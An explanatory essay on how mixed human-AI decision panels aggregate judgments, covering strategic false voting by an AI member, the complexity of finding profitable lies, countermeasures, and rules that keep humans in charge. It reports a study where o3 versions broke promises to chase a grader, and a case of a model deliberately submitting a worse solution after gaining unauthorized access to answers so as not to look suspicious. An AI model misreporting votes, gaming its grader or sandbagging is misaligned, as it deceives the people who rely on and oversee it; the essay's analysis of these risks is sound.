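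A panel that must reach a complete verdict is hard to protect from manipulation. According to Dietrich and List, only a dictatorship satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, responsiveness and non-manipulability on a path-connected agenda. *Responsiveness* means that, for every proposition that logic alone does not settle, the panel accepts it in at least one profile and rejects it in at least one other. The result resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, which shows that if a voting rule always picks a single winner and at least three candidates can win, it is immune to strategic voting only if it is a dictatorship.

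The device agenda is not path-connected as long as the connection rule is fixed, so the theorem does not apply to it. The unanimity rule gives this panel a complete and consistent verdict that no member can manipulate. But the only responsive rules that do this are the 31 oligarchies, so the panel would have to decide who holds a veto.

A weaker guarantee against manipulation may be enough. In *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, Botan and Endriss (2020) require a rule to be immune to manipulation only when majority voting gives consistent judgments on either the members' true ballots or the ballots that would result from the manipulation. They prove that the Kemeny and Slater rules meet this requirement. The requirement does not cover cases where majority voting gives inconsistent judgments on both sets of ballots.

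### What members want from the verdict

Dietrich and List distinguish *outcome-oriented* members, who care only about whether the panel's conclusion matches their own, from *reason-oriented* members, who care only about the panel's judgments on the premises, perhaps because those judgments will guide later cases. The premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for reason-oriented members but not for outcome-oriented ones. A reason-oriented AI member would be worse off if it voted falsely on safety, because the panel would then reject a premise that the AI accepts.

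Many members will care about both. *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information* (Terzopoulou and Endriss, 2019) considers members who count every disagreement with the panel equally. On the device panel, a sincere AI member disagrees with the verdict about effectiveness and approval. After its false vote, it disagrees about effectiveness and safety, so it still has two disagreements and has gained nothing. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that such members can never gain by misreporting under the premise-based procedure when the agenda has a single conclusion that requires all the premises.

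Adding a second conclusion can change this. In an example adapted from Endriss, two people and an AI member form a panel to look for faults in a device. The panel will recall the device if the battery or the casing is faulty, and will warn doctors if the battery or the software is faulty. One person finds no fault, the other finds only a battery fault, and the AI member finds faults in the casing and the software. If all three vote sincerely, the panel rejects each fault by two votes to one, so it neither recalls the device nor warns doctors. The AI member disagrees with four of the panel's five judgments. If it falsely reports a battery fault, the panel accepts that fault and takes both actions. The AI member now disagrees with the panel about the battery but agrees about the recall and the warning, so its disagreements fall from four to three.

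Members who put the outcome first but also care about the record face a different problem. Suppose H3 and the AI member both have this motivation on the original device panel. If only the AI member lies, the verdict is "effective, unsafe, refuse", which is H3's judgment set. If only H3 lies, the verdict is "ineffective, safe, refuse", which is the AI member's. Both want a refusal, but each would rather the other lied to get it. If each waits for the other and neither lies, the panel approves the device. If both lie, the panel finds the device ineffective and unsafe, which only H4 believes.

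#### When every member cares only about the outcome

An outcome-oriented opponent of approval can vote "no" on both premises. This never makes approval more likely and sometimes prevents it. Supporters of approval already accept both premises, so they have no reason to misreport. If every opponent does this, each premise gets as many "yes" votes as approval would get in a direct vote. The panel therefore reaches the same conclusion as under the conclusion-based procedure, a result that Dietrich and List call strategic equivalence.

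On the original device panel, H3, H4 and the AI member would vote "no" on both premises. Each premise would fail by three votes to two, so the panel would refuse the device, just as it would if it voted only on approval. But it would also record two findings that most of its members believe are false. If the panel expects its members to care only about the outcome, a vote on the premises adds only unreliable reasons to the decision.

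The direction of false votes depends on the connection rule. When any one reason is enough, as in "recall the device if and only if it is ineffective or unsafe", supporters of the recall have an incentive to exaggerate. A member who considers the device ineffective but safe would vote that it is both ineffective and unsafe.

Strategic voting also removes the premise-based procedure's advantage in approving good devices. In the earlier example of three members who are each right about each premise 70% of the time, outcome-oriented voting by all three lowers the chance of approving a good device from 61% to 49%, the same as for a vote on the conclusion. If only the AI member votes this way, the chance is 53%, so a single strategic member removes most of the advantage. With one strategic member, however, the panel correctly refuses a device with only one of the two qualities 87% of the time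 instead of 83%. A strategic AI member therefore makes the panel stricter, which improves some decisions, but it also makes the panel's findings less reliable.

### What a trained model might pursue

According to Dietrich and List, which motivation a setting brings out in people is an empirical question. For an AI member, the answer depends partly on training. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic process called a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards.

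Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

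| Version of o3 | Promise broken when documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty, so the important figure is the gap between the two columns. That gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied by test.

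These versions of o3 had no safety training and none sat on a panel, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often a released model would misreport a judgment. The result does show that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes will score well. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is closer to a false ballot, since the model reported something other than the best answer it had.

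If an AI member behaves this way, its incentives on a panel depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The table below applies Dietrich and List's definitions to four possibilities.

| What the AI member takes the grader to reward | Can it gain by misreporting under the premise-based procedure? | Can it gain by misreporting in a vote on the conclusion alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Panel findings on the premises that match its own judgments | no | no |
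| A panel decision that matches its own judgment | yes | no |
| Ballots that match the human majority | yes | yes |
| The decision its operator wants, whatever the evidence | yes | yes |

The theorems showing that the conclusion-based procedure resists manipulation do not cover the cases in the last two rows. An AI member that seeks agreement with the majority might vote to approve a device it judges ineffective, and choosing between these procedures would not prevent this. Its vote would also add little information to the human votes.

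The people who train and instruct the AI member can try to put it in the first row by evaluating it on its answers to each premise rather than on the panel's decisions. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, which suggests that such incentives can work. But the same sensitivity means that the good behaviour could disappear if the model comes to believe that something else is rewarded.

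An AI member may vote falsely on a premise without doing so strategically. A language model that settles on "refuse" before it answers the separate questions might give answers that fit the refusal. The panel would reach the same false finding on safety, even if nothing in the system had calculated the effect of the vote.

### What an AI member knows about the other votes

The AI member's false vote on safety works because two humans accept safety, two reject it, and effectiveness passes anyway. A member who doesn't know this might hesitate to lie. Terzopoulou and Endriss represent a member's information as the set of profiles it considers possible. They assume members are very cautious, so a member lies only if the lie helps in at least one of these profiles and does no harm in any.

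An outcome-oriented member who opposes approval and doesn't care about the record can vote "no" on both premises without risk, even with no information about the other votes.

Incomplete knowledge of the other votes does restrain a cautious member that cares most about the outcome but also about the record. Suppose the AI member knows that H1 and H2 favour approval and that H3 and H4 oppose it, but not why H3 and H4 do. If H3 thinks the device is effective but unsafe and H4 thinks it is neither, a false "no" on safety prevents the approval. If both think it is neither, effectiveness fails anyway, and the lie only puts a false finding on the record. The AI member can't rule out the second case, so it votes sincerely. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that hiding the votes on two premises is enough to stop such members from manipulating the premise-based procedure, even if they know everything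 else. On a long agenda, those votes are a small share of the available information.

Other rules can also be safe from manipulation when members don't know each other's ballots. The plurality rule, which adopts the most common ballot, approves the device because H1 and H2 vote alike. If the AI member knows the other ballots, it can copy H4's no-no-no and create a tie, which leads to a refusal if the tie-break favours refusal. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that, on panels of at least seven, the plurality rule is strategy-proof for members who know nothing about the other ballots and want the panel to agree with them. But the rule that adopts the ballot with the smallest average distance from the others can be manipulated even by members with no information.

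It may be hard to keep an AI member from working out how the other members will vote. It might predict each vote from their comments on the file, their earlier votes and the minutes of past meetings. SKAI already analyses past board decisions, although the published record doesn't show whether it can predict individual directors' votes.

A system that works with probabilities may also take risks that the cautious member in the model avoids. Suppose the AI member considers each human equally likely to submit any of the four permitted judgment sets. When its false "no" changes the finding on safety, it also prevents an approval in 5 cases out of 16, because approval would have required at least three of the four humans to accept effectiveness. In the other 11 cases, it makes the finding wrong without changing the outcome. On average, lying is worthwhile if the AI member values the right outcome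 more than 3.2 times as much as a correct finding on safety. If it can predict that three humans will accept effectiveness, lying is worthwhile whenever it values the outcome more than the finding.

### Whether an AI member can work out the best lie

Computer scientists have asked whether a manipulable rule might be safe in practice because a profitable lie is too hard to find. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) showed in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that, under the premise-based procedure, deciding whether a member who counts all disagreements equally can gain by misreporting is NP-complete. This means that probably no method solves every large case quickly. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, in *Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Judgment Aggregation for Premise-Based Quota Rules*, extended the analysis to other thresholds for accepting premises and to members with other preferences.

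The Kemeny rule is harder still to manipulate by this standard. The manipulation problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger (De Haan, 2016, *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*). De Haan explains that the problem is harder because the manipulator has to guess a false ballot and then work out the panel's result for that guess, and the second step is already hard for a long agenda.

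These results concern the worst case. Endriss notes that the proof for the premise-based procedure relies on agendas with large formulas, and real connection rules are often short. Bredereck and Luo (2024), in *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas*, show that several versions of the problem become easy when each conclusion has a simple form, such as "at least one of these premises is true", but others remain hard. If members count all disagreements equally and the conclusions join premises with "or" and no "not", the problem is easy when each conclusion joins two premises and NP-hard when each joins three.

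Bredereck and Luo also point out that a member can change the finding on a premise only if the other votes on it are close enough to make that member pivotal. A manipulator can ignore the premises on which it isn't pivotal. If an agenda has fifty independent premises but the AI member is pivotal on only six, it has to compare just 64 combinations of answers, which a computer can do immediately.

Practical methods exist for the harder rules too. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* proves that manipulation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the Kemeny, Slater and Young rules and two others, even when the manipulator wants to secure only one proposition. It also presents a program that searches for false ballots. The program tries a ballot, checks whether it guarantees the desired result, and uses each failure to rule out many similar ballots. It also covers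 *bribery*, in which an outsider changes the ballots of several members. If several AI members run on the same model, a single change to their shared instructions could change all their ballots.

On the device panel, computing power hardly matters. Each member has four permitted ballots, so the AI member has only three false ones to try, and an outcome-oriented opponent of approval can vote "no" twice without calculating anything. Computational hardness could matter for a member with more complicated aims on a long agenda, but a panel that relies on it takes the risk that someone will run a good search program on its particular questions.

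#### Testing language models as strategic voters

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 invented elections to test whether language models find and use lies that get a better result under their assigned preferences. Each election has five voters, three to five candidates and one of five voting rules. The model receives a ranking of the candidates to treat as its true preferences, together with the voting rule and all the other ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could submit to determine whether any lie would help and which would help most. A lie would help in half of the elections.

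The test distinguishes between voting sincerely when a lie would help, finding a lie that helps, trying a lie that fails, and lying with nothing to gain. Each election comes with four versions of the instructions, which ask for a sincere vote, ask the model to get the best possible winner, stress the importance of honest voting, or present the model as an expert in voting theory. As a baseline, a voter who picks valid ballots at random improves the result in 22% of the elections where that is possible. In elections where no lie helps, the random voter still submits an insincere ballot 93% of the time. The paper reports only baselines like these, with no results for language models, and its literature review found no peer-reviewed measurements of the same kind.

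Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 small and large neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods with limited information. The networks learned comparatively easily to manipulate the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place in each ranking. They had more difficulty with instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round. The voting rule can therefore affect how easily a system learns to manipulate it, even when every rule compared can be manipulated in theory.

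Both designs use elections between candidates, not votes on linked propositions. A version for panels would be easy to build, because a program can list every permitted ballot on a short agenda. It should also vary the instructions, since a model that votes sincerely under one wording may not under another. SKAI's instructions are not public, so an outsider doesn't know which wording to test.

### Countermeasures and their costs

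#### Secret and simultaneous votes

If the members of the device panel vote in turn and the AI member votes last, the earlier votes stand at three to one for effectiveness and two to two on safety. The AI member can then infer that a "no" on safety will prevent the approval. Simultaneous voting removes this advantage with almost no drawback. The order can also matter when a board votes in absentia, as the Samruk-Kazyna board often does, because whoever submits the AI member's ballot may be able to see the others first.

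Secret ballots help only against members that care about their voting record as well as the outcome, and only if those members can't predict how others will vote. To prevent such predictions, the panel might have to withhold its discussion and past votes from the AI member, which could also make that member's judgments less well informed. If the ballots stayed secret permanently, nobody outside the panel could tell how the AI member voted. Publishing them after the count avoids this but gives the AI member more data for predicting the next vote.

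#### Voting only on the conclusion

If members vote only on whether to approve a device, no member that wants the panel's decision to match its own judgment has an incentive to misreport. But the panel then has no collective reasons for its decision, and it is less likely to approve good devices than if members voted sincerely on the premises.

A panel that gives up its findings loses reliable information if its members would have voted sincerely on the premises. It loses less if they care only about the outcome, because strategic votes would have distorted the findings anyway. A panel that has to issue findings by law can't choose this option, so it has more reason to look for ways to get its members to vote sincerely on the premises.

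#### Requiring reasons

The panel can require every member to support each answer with evidence from the file. The AI member would then have to identify a hazard to vote "no" on safety, and the other members could check it. This makes a false vote harder to defend when the premises are easy to check, as with a failure rate in a published trial. The requirement helps less when a premise calls for an overall assessment, because a language model can write a plausible case for either answer.

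An explanation is also weak evidence of why a model voted a certain way. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them in its reasoning, and that the reasoning often doesn't match the final action. The panel should therefore judge the AI member's reasons by whether the evidence supports them, although checking this takes the human members' time. The requirement should apply to humans too, because H3 has the same incentive as the AI member.

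#### Asking the AI member one question at a time

A panel can also separate the questions for an AI member in a way it cannot for a person. It can run the system once on effectiveness and once on safety, without giving either run the other question, the connection rule or the human votes. The safety run then has no information about whether a false "no" would change the outcome.

This protection is incomplete. If the file makes clear that a company is seeking approval, a system that favours refusal could still vote "no" in every run, since a "no" never helps the device to pass. Whoever divides the file can also influence the answers by choosing what each run receives. The separate runs may miss facts that bear on both questions, such as the fact that the effective dose is dangerous.

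## Rules that preserve human authority

An AI member can help defeat all the human members even when every member votes truthfully. Suppose the members of the device panel hold these views.

| Member | *a*: effective? | *b*: safe? | *c*: approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | yes | no | no |
| H2 | yes | no | no |
| H3 | no | yes | no |
| H4 | no | yes | no |
| AI | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | **yes (3–2)** | **yes (3–2)** | **no (4–1)** |

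Under the premise-based procedure, the panel votes three to two that the device is effective and three to two that it is safe, so it approves the device even though all four humans oppose approval. Without the AI member, both votes would tie and the device would not pass.

Such cases should be rare. If the members pick permitted judgment sets at random, the premise-based procedure approves against all four humans in 6 of the 1,024 profiles. It approves against three of the four in another 72.

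The approval may also be correct. Two humans accept each premise and two reject it, so if the humans are equally accurate, their votes cancel out and only the AI member's vote carries information. Suppose that each premise is as likely to be true as false and that all errors are independent. If the AI member is right 90% of the time, the device is both effective and safe with probability 0.9² = 0.81, despite unanimous human opposition. If it is right only 70% of the time, the probability is 0.49. A panel that wants to refuse the device in either case needs a reason other than accuracy, such as that the humans have to answer for the decision, or that nobody knows how accurate the AI member is on devices of this kind.

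### Four conditions

The theory of judgment aggregation mostly treats members alike, so it has no ready-made definition of human authority. People who want humans to "stay in charge" of a panel could mean any of these conditions:

- *Human unanimity*: if all the human members accept a proposition, the panel accepts it.
- *Human majority*: the panel never accepts a proposition that more than half of the human members reject.
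- *Human consent*: the panel approves only if at least *k* human members accept approval, where the panel fixes *k* in advance.
- *Reserved questions*: on certain listed questions, the panel's judgment depends only on the human members' answers.

Human consent restricts approvals but not refusals, so an AI member could still block an approval that every human wants. The table applies the first three conditions to the device panel, with *k* = 2.

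| Rule | Human unanimity | Human majority | Human consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every question | yes | yes | yes |
| Premise-based procedure | no | no | no |
| Conclusion-based procedure | on approval only | yes | yes |
| "Yes" only if all five members agree | no | no | yes |
| Quota of four votes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kemeny rule, ties broken in favour of human majorities | yes | yes | yes |

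The three rules that pass every test have familiar drawbacks. Majority voting can produce contradictory verdicts, the quota can leave the panel without a decision, and the Kemeny rule, which picks the consistent verdict closest to the ballots, is hard to explain. The Kemeny rule also passes only with the right tie-break. When this panel's majority judgments are inconsistent, at least one of *a*, *b* and ¬*c* has the support of only two humans and the AI member. The tie-break can overturn that judgment without going against a human majority.

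None of these rules reserves a question for the humans, because each counts the AI member's answer to every question it decides.

### Human majorities can contradict one another

The human majority condition can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a panel has three humans and any number of AI members. One human answers yes-yes-yes, one yes-no-no and one no-yes-no. Two of the three humans accept *a*, two accept *b* and two reject *c*. If the panel has to answer every question and may not go against a human majority, it must find the device effective and safe but refuse it. The AI members' votes make no difference. Five humans can produce the same contradiction.

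The four humans on the device panel cannot form majorities for *a*, *b* and ¬*c* at the same time. Those majorities would need nine votes in total, and four consistent humans can cast at most eight of them. The same count justifies a quota of four votes. This no longer holds if approval also depends on whether the device is affordable. If one human supports approval and the other three each doubt a different criterion, every criterion passes by three votes to one, but approval fails by three to one.

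A panel that wants human majorities to prevail therefore has to choose on which questions they prevail. With an odd number of humans, the test for minimal inconsistent sets shows which choices keep the panel's judgments consistent. On the device agenda, human majorities can decide any two of the three questions, but not all three. If they decide effectiveness and safety, the panel may approve a device that most humans want to refuse. If they decide effectiveness and approval, the panel may have to declare a device unsafe although most humans think it is safe.

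If a panel accepts every judgment that all its human members share, those judgments will never contradict one another. The panel can therefore apply this rule to every question, provided that it gives no one else the right to settle any of them.

### What a veto does to the reasons

The simplest remedy for the opening case is to let the humans veto an approval. If the four humans do so, the panel refuses the device, but its record still contains two findings that together require approval. The premise-based procedure was meant to prevent this contradiction. The panel can deal with it in three ways.

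The panel can reopen a premise. The humans are evenly split on both, so the panel cannot tell from their votes which one to give up. If it sets aside the AI member's votes on both premises, neither premise has a majority, and the panel can say that it has not found the device effective or safe. If it reopens only one, whoever chooses the premise also decides whether the panel tells the manufacturer that its device is ineffective or that it is unsafe.

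It can also record the refusal without any findings, but then the vote on the premises was wasted, and the manufacturer is given no reasons that it could contest.

Finally, the panel can change the connection rule to "approve if and only if the device is effective and safe and at least two humans consent". The record is then consistent and shows why the panel rejected the device. But this rule may be unlawful if effectiveness and safety are the only legal grounds for refusal.

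*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes a prototype in which AI agents prepare a recommendation and a human can intervene at any point. If a question requires human judgment, the system produces no recommendation until the human answers or explicitly defers it. A human override replaces the recommendation, and the system stores the stated reason and any unresolved objections. When a premise changes, the system finds the conclusions that depend on it and marks those that have lost all their support.

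In 600 computer-generated cases, this method found the same affected items as a complete search while inspecting about 15% of the items. In a separate pilot with 12 invented decisions, the system produced a valid new decision in six cases and abstained in the other six. Manivannan did not test it with human users. The method works forwards, from a changed premise to the conclusions that rest on it, but after a veto the panel has to work backwards, and the connection rule establishes only that at least one premise must be dropped.

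#### Consent to each answer and consent to the decision

Some rules guarantee that a human has agreed to every answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies one in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The result always matches a majority vote of the two people and the AI, but often without consulting the second person. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors, the rule is right 87% of the time and the second person decides 34% of cases.

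This rule works for a single question but not for linked ones. Suppose the first person thinks the device is effective but unsafe, the second thinks it is safe but ineffective, and the AI thinks it is both safe and effective. If the panel applies the rule to each premise, the first person and the AI agree that the device is effective. They disagree on safety, so the second person decides that it is safe, and the panel approves it. A human has agreed to each finding, but both humans oppose the decision. If the decision itself requires human consent, the panel has to ask the humans about it directly.

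A panel with one human and one AI system has even fewer options. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) compares a rule that accepts a device only if both members do with a rule that accepts it if either does. With the same accuracies as before, the stricter rule accepts 63% of good devices and 3% of bad ones, while the looser rule accepts 97% of good devices and 37% of bad ones. Only the stricter rule requires human consent, but it also gives the AI a veto. If the human must consent and the AI cannot block, the human decides alone.

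### Reserving questions for humans

The panel can let only humans vote on certain premises, instead of giving them a veto at the end. The table compares the two approaches under the premise-based procedure, for members who pick permitted judgment sets at random. A tie among the humans counts as "no".

| Safeguard | Approvals in 1,024 profiles | Approvals that three or four humans oppose | Refusals despite findings of "effective" and "safe" |
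|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 78 | 0 |
| One human must accept approval | 250 | 72 | 6 |
| Two humans must accept approval | 178 | 0 | 78 |
| Three humans must accept approval | 52 | 0 | 204 |
| Only humans vote on safety | 160 | 24 | 0 |
| Only humans vote on both premises | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Reserving questions for the humans never produces a refusal that contradicts the panel's findings. Reserving safety alone prevents any approval that all four humans oppose. In the opening case, the humans would tie on safety and the panel would refuse the device. With only safety reserved, however, 24 approvals would still go against three of the four humans. Reserving both premises removes these too, but it makes the AI member an adviser.

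A veto suits a panel that wants human authority because its human members are liable for the final decision. Reserving questions for humans makes more sense when the panel considers some judgments unsuitable for an AI system, whatever the outcome.

#### Facts for the AI, values for the humans

A natural division is to let the AI member settle questions of fact and the humans settle questions of value. This is a version of the *distributed premise-based procedure* in List's *Group knowledge and group rationality*. A separate group of specialists decides each premise by majority vote, and the panel derives the conclusion from their findings. List had groups of people in mind, but a group of specialists could consist of a single AI member.

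A debate in revolutionary France shows both the appeal of this division and its danger. In 1789, the Constituent Assembly had to decide whether the legislature should have one chamber or two. In *Collective Wisdom*, List draws on Jon Elster's account and reduces the question to two premises, that stabilizing the regime was desirable (a value judgment) and that two chambers would stabilize it (a factual one). The reactionaries thought two chambers would bring stability, which they did not want. The radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers would have the opposite effect. Only the moderates, about a third of the Assembly, accepted both premises. The Assembly voted directly on the proposal and rejected it.

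Suppose a similar assembly today voted on the question of values and left the factual question to an AI member. Two of the three groups want stability, so the assembly would accept the evaluative premise, and the AI member's answer to the factual question would then decide the outcome. If the AI answered "yes", the assembly would adopt two chambers against the wishes of two thirds of its members.

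Many questions also mix facts and values. The answer to "Is the device safe?" depends on how often the device fails and how many failures are acceptable. If a panel assigns safety to the AI member as a factual question, the AI member judges both. The panel could instead ask the AI member whether the failure rate is below 1% and leave the humans to decide whether 1% is low enough. Whoever divides the question has the same power as anyone else who drafts the premises.

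#### How good a specialist has to be

According to List, specialists may judge their own premise better than the whole group would, but fewer people vote on it, so their errors cancel out less. In a group of 50 divided between two premises, a modest gain in individual accuracy is enough to make up for this. If members are right 60% of the time when they judge everything, the divided group is more accurate if specialists are right more than 64% of the time. If members start at 75%, specialists have to exceed 83%.

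On a small panel, a specialist has to be very accurate to do better alone than the panel does by voting. Suppose that four humans are each right about a factual premise 70% of the time, with independent errors, and the AI member is right 85% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 88% of the time, so the panel would lose accuracy by leaving the question to the AI member. The AI member does better alone only if it is right more than about 89% of the time.

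### When divided rights clash with unanimity

A distributed procedure can produce a decision that nobody supports, as in the earlier case of the clinician and the AI member. In another example, the AI member decides effectiveness and the four humans decide safety. The AI member judges the device effective but unsafe, while all four humans judge it safe but ineffective. The panel then has to approve the device, although all five members oppose this. In the opening case, the AI member at least agreed with the result.

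Dietrich and List (2008), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove the general theorem behind such clashes. The theorem generalizes the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 result that individual rights can conflict with preferences that everyone shares. In one of their examples, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed some threshold, and the other half are experts on whether such emissions would cause global warming. Each half answers "yes" to its own question but rejects the other half's claim, and every member denies that there will be global warming. The committee cannot accept both groups' expert judgments and keep its unanimous one, because the two expert claims together imply that there will be global warming.

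The theorem depends on how the propositions are logically related. Two propositions are *conditionally dependent* if some answer to one and some answer to the other are each consistent with a set of other propositions on the agenda, but the two answers together are not. For example, *a* and *b* are conditionally dependent because the panel can accept either one with ¬*c*, but not both. An agenda is *connected* if every two of its propositions are conditionally dependent. The device agenda is connected, since ¬*a* and ¬*b* are also each inconsistent with *c*, even without any other proposition.

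Dietrich and List show that on a connected agenda, no rule with consistent results and universal domain can do both of the following:

- accept every proposition that all members accept;
- give each of two members, or two groups with no member in common, the right to settle at least one question.

A group's right can be very weak here, since the panel has to follow the group only when its members are unanimous. The theorem therefore covers a panel on which the AI member decides one question and the humans can decide another only if they all agree.

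A mixed panel can face an even simpler conflict with the same structure. Suppose the AI member alone decides effectiveness, and the panel adopts any judgment that all the humans share on safety and approval. If the AI member judges the device effective while all the humans judge it safe but ineffective, the panel must inconsistently find the device effective and safe but refuse it. So a panel with this agenda cannot both let the AI member alone decide one question and always follow the humans' unanimous judgments on the other two. If only the humans have reserved questions, the theorem does not apply, because it requires two holders of rights.

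#### Ways out

Dietrich and List describe several ways to avoid the conflict. In one, a member *defers* to the others by adopting their judgments on the questions that belong to them. If at least one member does so, some rule can respect both the rights and all unanimous judgments. Suppose the AI member defers to the humans on safety. It already considers the device effective, so it must now answer yes to all three questions. Opposition to approval is no longer unanimous, and the formal conflict disappears. But the panel still approves the device against the wishes of all four humans, so the AI member's deference does not restore human authority.

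The humans could instead defer to the AI member on effectiveness. They would then accept both premises and support the approval. This solves the problem if they have good reason to trust the AI member's answer, but humans who routinely copy an AI system's answers no longer provide a check on it.

A member can also remain *agnostic* and give no judgment on questions that belong to others. An AI member that judges only effectiveness cannot join a unanimous vote against approval. This again removes the formal conflict, although the humans still oppose approval.

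The panel could make the AI member's right conditional. For example, its finding on effectiveness might stand unless all the humans reject approval, in which case the humans decide effectiveness themselves. In the device example, they would find the device ineffective, and the panel could refuse it with a consistent record. Under this rule, the panel never approves a device that all the humans want to refuse. But it can still overrule a unanimous human view, because it has to refuse any device the AI member finds ineffective, even when all four humans want to approve it. The rule also lets humans who dislike an outcome change a finding of fact.

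Rights to decide different questions do not conflict if the questions are not conditionally dependent. A panel could therefore let an AI member decide alone on questions that have no bearing on the humans' questions. Dietrich and List compare this to people who each live on their own desert island, and they think such cases are rare.

The theorem also doesn't cover one-sided vetoes. When the panel has to answer every question, the theorem does extend to vetoes over both a proposition and its negation. If a member can block both "safe" and "unsafe", a panel that has to choose one must follow that member. A veto over "yes" alone doesn't give a member this control. Under the unanimity rule, everyone can veto "yes" on every question, and the panel still respects every unanimous judgment.

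For factual questions, Dietrich and List treat the choice between expert rights and unanimity as depending on which is more likely to lead to the truth. That depends on how accurate the experts and the other members are and on whether their errors are independent. If a panel values human authority for its own sake, evidence about accuracy won't be enough to choose between the rules.

### Consulting the AI only on open questions

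A panel can also rank its members and turn to the AI member only when the humans have left something undecided. On the device panel, this could work as follows:

1. The panel records each answer that more than half of the humans give.
2. It adds whatever follows from these answers.
3. It asks the AI member about any premise that is still open.
4. It derives the conclusion, unless the humans have already settled it.

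On the panel's original ballots, the humans accept effectiveness by three votes to one and tie on safety and approval. The AI member votes that the device is safe, so the panel approves it. The AI member opposes approval, but only because it considers the device ineffective, and the humans have already settled that question. The panel should therefore ask it only about premises. If the panel asked about approval instead, the AI member would vote "no", and the panel would have to declare the device unsafe even though the AI member considers it safe.

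In the opening case, the humans reject approval and tie on both premises. The AI member would accept both, but the panel no longer can, because approval has been rejected. It has to conclude that the device is unsafe if it considers effectiveness first, or ineffective if it considers safety first. It would do better to stop after step 2 and record only that it has not found the device to be both effective and safe.

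This rule satisfies human unanimity and human majority on the device panel. On a panel with three or five humans, step 1 can produce a contradiction, so the panel would need another way to combine the human votes.

A stricter hierarchy ranks individuals, with the chair at the top and the AI member at the bottom. On each question, the panel adopts the answer of the highest-ranking member who gives one. If the chair answers every question, the chair is a dictator. If the humans tend to leave technical questions blank, the AI member decides them, and its power grows without a vote to increase it.

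### Weights and voting power

An AI member still breaks the humans' ties when it is limited to half a vote or any smaller fraction.

A member's voting power can be measured by counting how often their vote decides the result. Four humans can vote "yes" or "no" in 16 ways. In six of these they split evenly, and an AI member decides the result whether it has a full vote or half a vote. Even when the AI has only half a vote, each human also decides the result in six of the 16 ways the other members can vote, so all five members have equal power.

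The number of humans matters more than the weight. In the table, a question needs more than half of the total weight to pass.

| Humans, with one vote each | AI member's weight | Human vote patterns in which the AI member is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ½ | 6 of 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 of 16 |
| 4 | 2½ | 14 of 16 |
| 5 | ½ | 0 of 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 of 32 |
| 5 | 1½ | 20 of 32 |

With five humans on the panel, an AI member with half a vote can never change the outcome, because the humans never tie and their smallest majority is one vote. An AI member with a full vote can turn a human majority of three to two into a tie, which defeats the proposal. It can then block a proposal that most humans support, but it cannot carry one that most humans oppose. The same is true of a board of seven humans and one AI member, the composition Samruk-Kazyna reported in 2026, if a tied proposal fails.

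These counts treat all vote patterns as equally likely. The AI member decides the outcome less often when the humans usually agree. If each of the four humans independently votes "yes" with probability 0.9, they tie about 5% of the time instead of 38%.

#### Weights that follow accuracy

If accuracy were the only goal, a panel would weight its members' votes by how accurate they are. List reports that weighted majority voting can be more accurate than the best member alone if the weight of each vote is proportional to log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), where *r* is that member's probability of being right. This assumes that members' errors are independent. On a panel of four humans who are each right 70% of the time and one AI that is right 90% of the time, the AI's vote would have about 2.6 times the weight of a human's. The AI would then prevail unless all four humans voted against it.

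This arrangement breaks the human majority condition, because the AI member and one human could outvote the other three. The panel would be right on a single question 92% of the time. With equal votes it would be right 89% of the time, slightly less than the AI member alone (90%). Respecting human majorities therefore lowers accuracy here by about three percentage points. There is no loss if the AI member is right less than about 84% of the time, because its ideal weight is then less than two human votes and it can only break ties.

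The calculation also shows that a panel has to know an AI member's true accuracy before it can justify giving that member a larger weight. If an AI member with a true accuracy of 80% received a weight of 2.6 by mistake, it would overrule three humans in cases where the humans are more likely to be right.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act protects human authority in some settings, although it does not define that authority in terms of votes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

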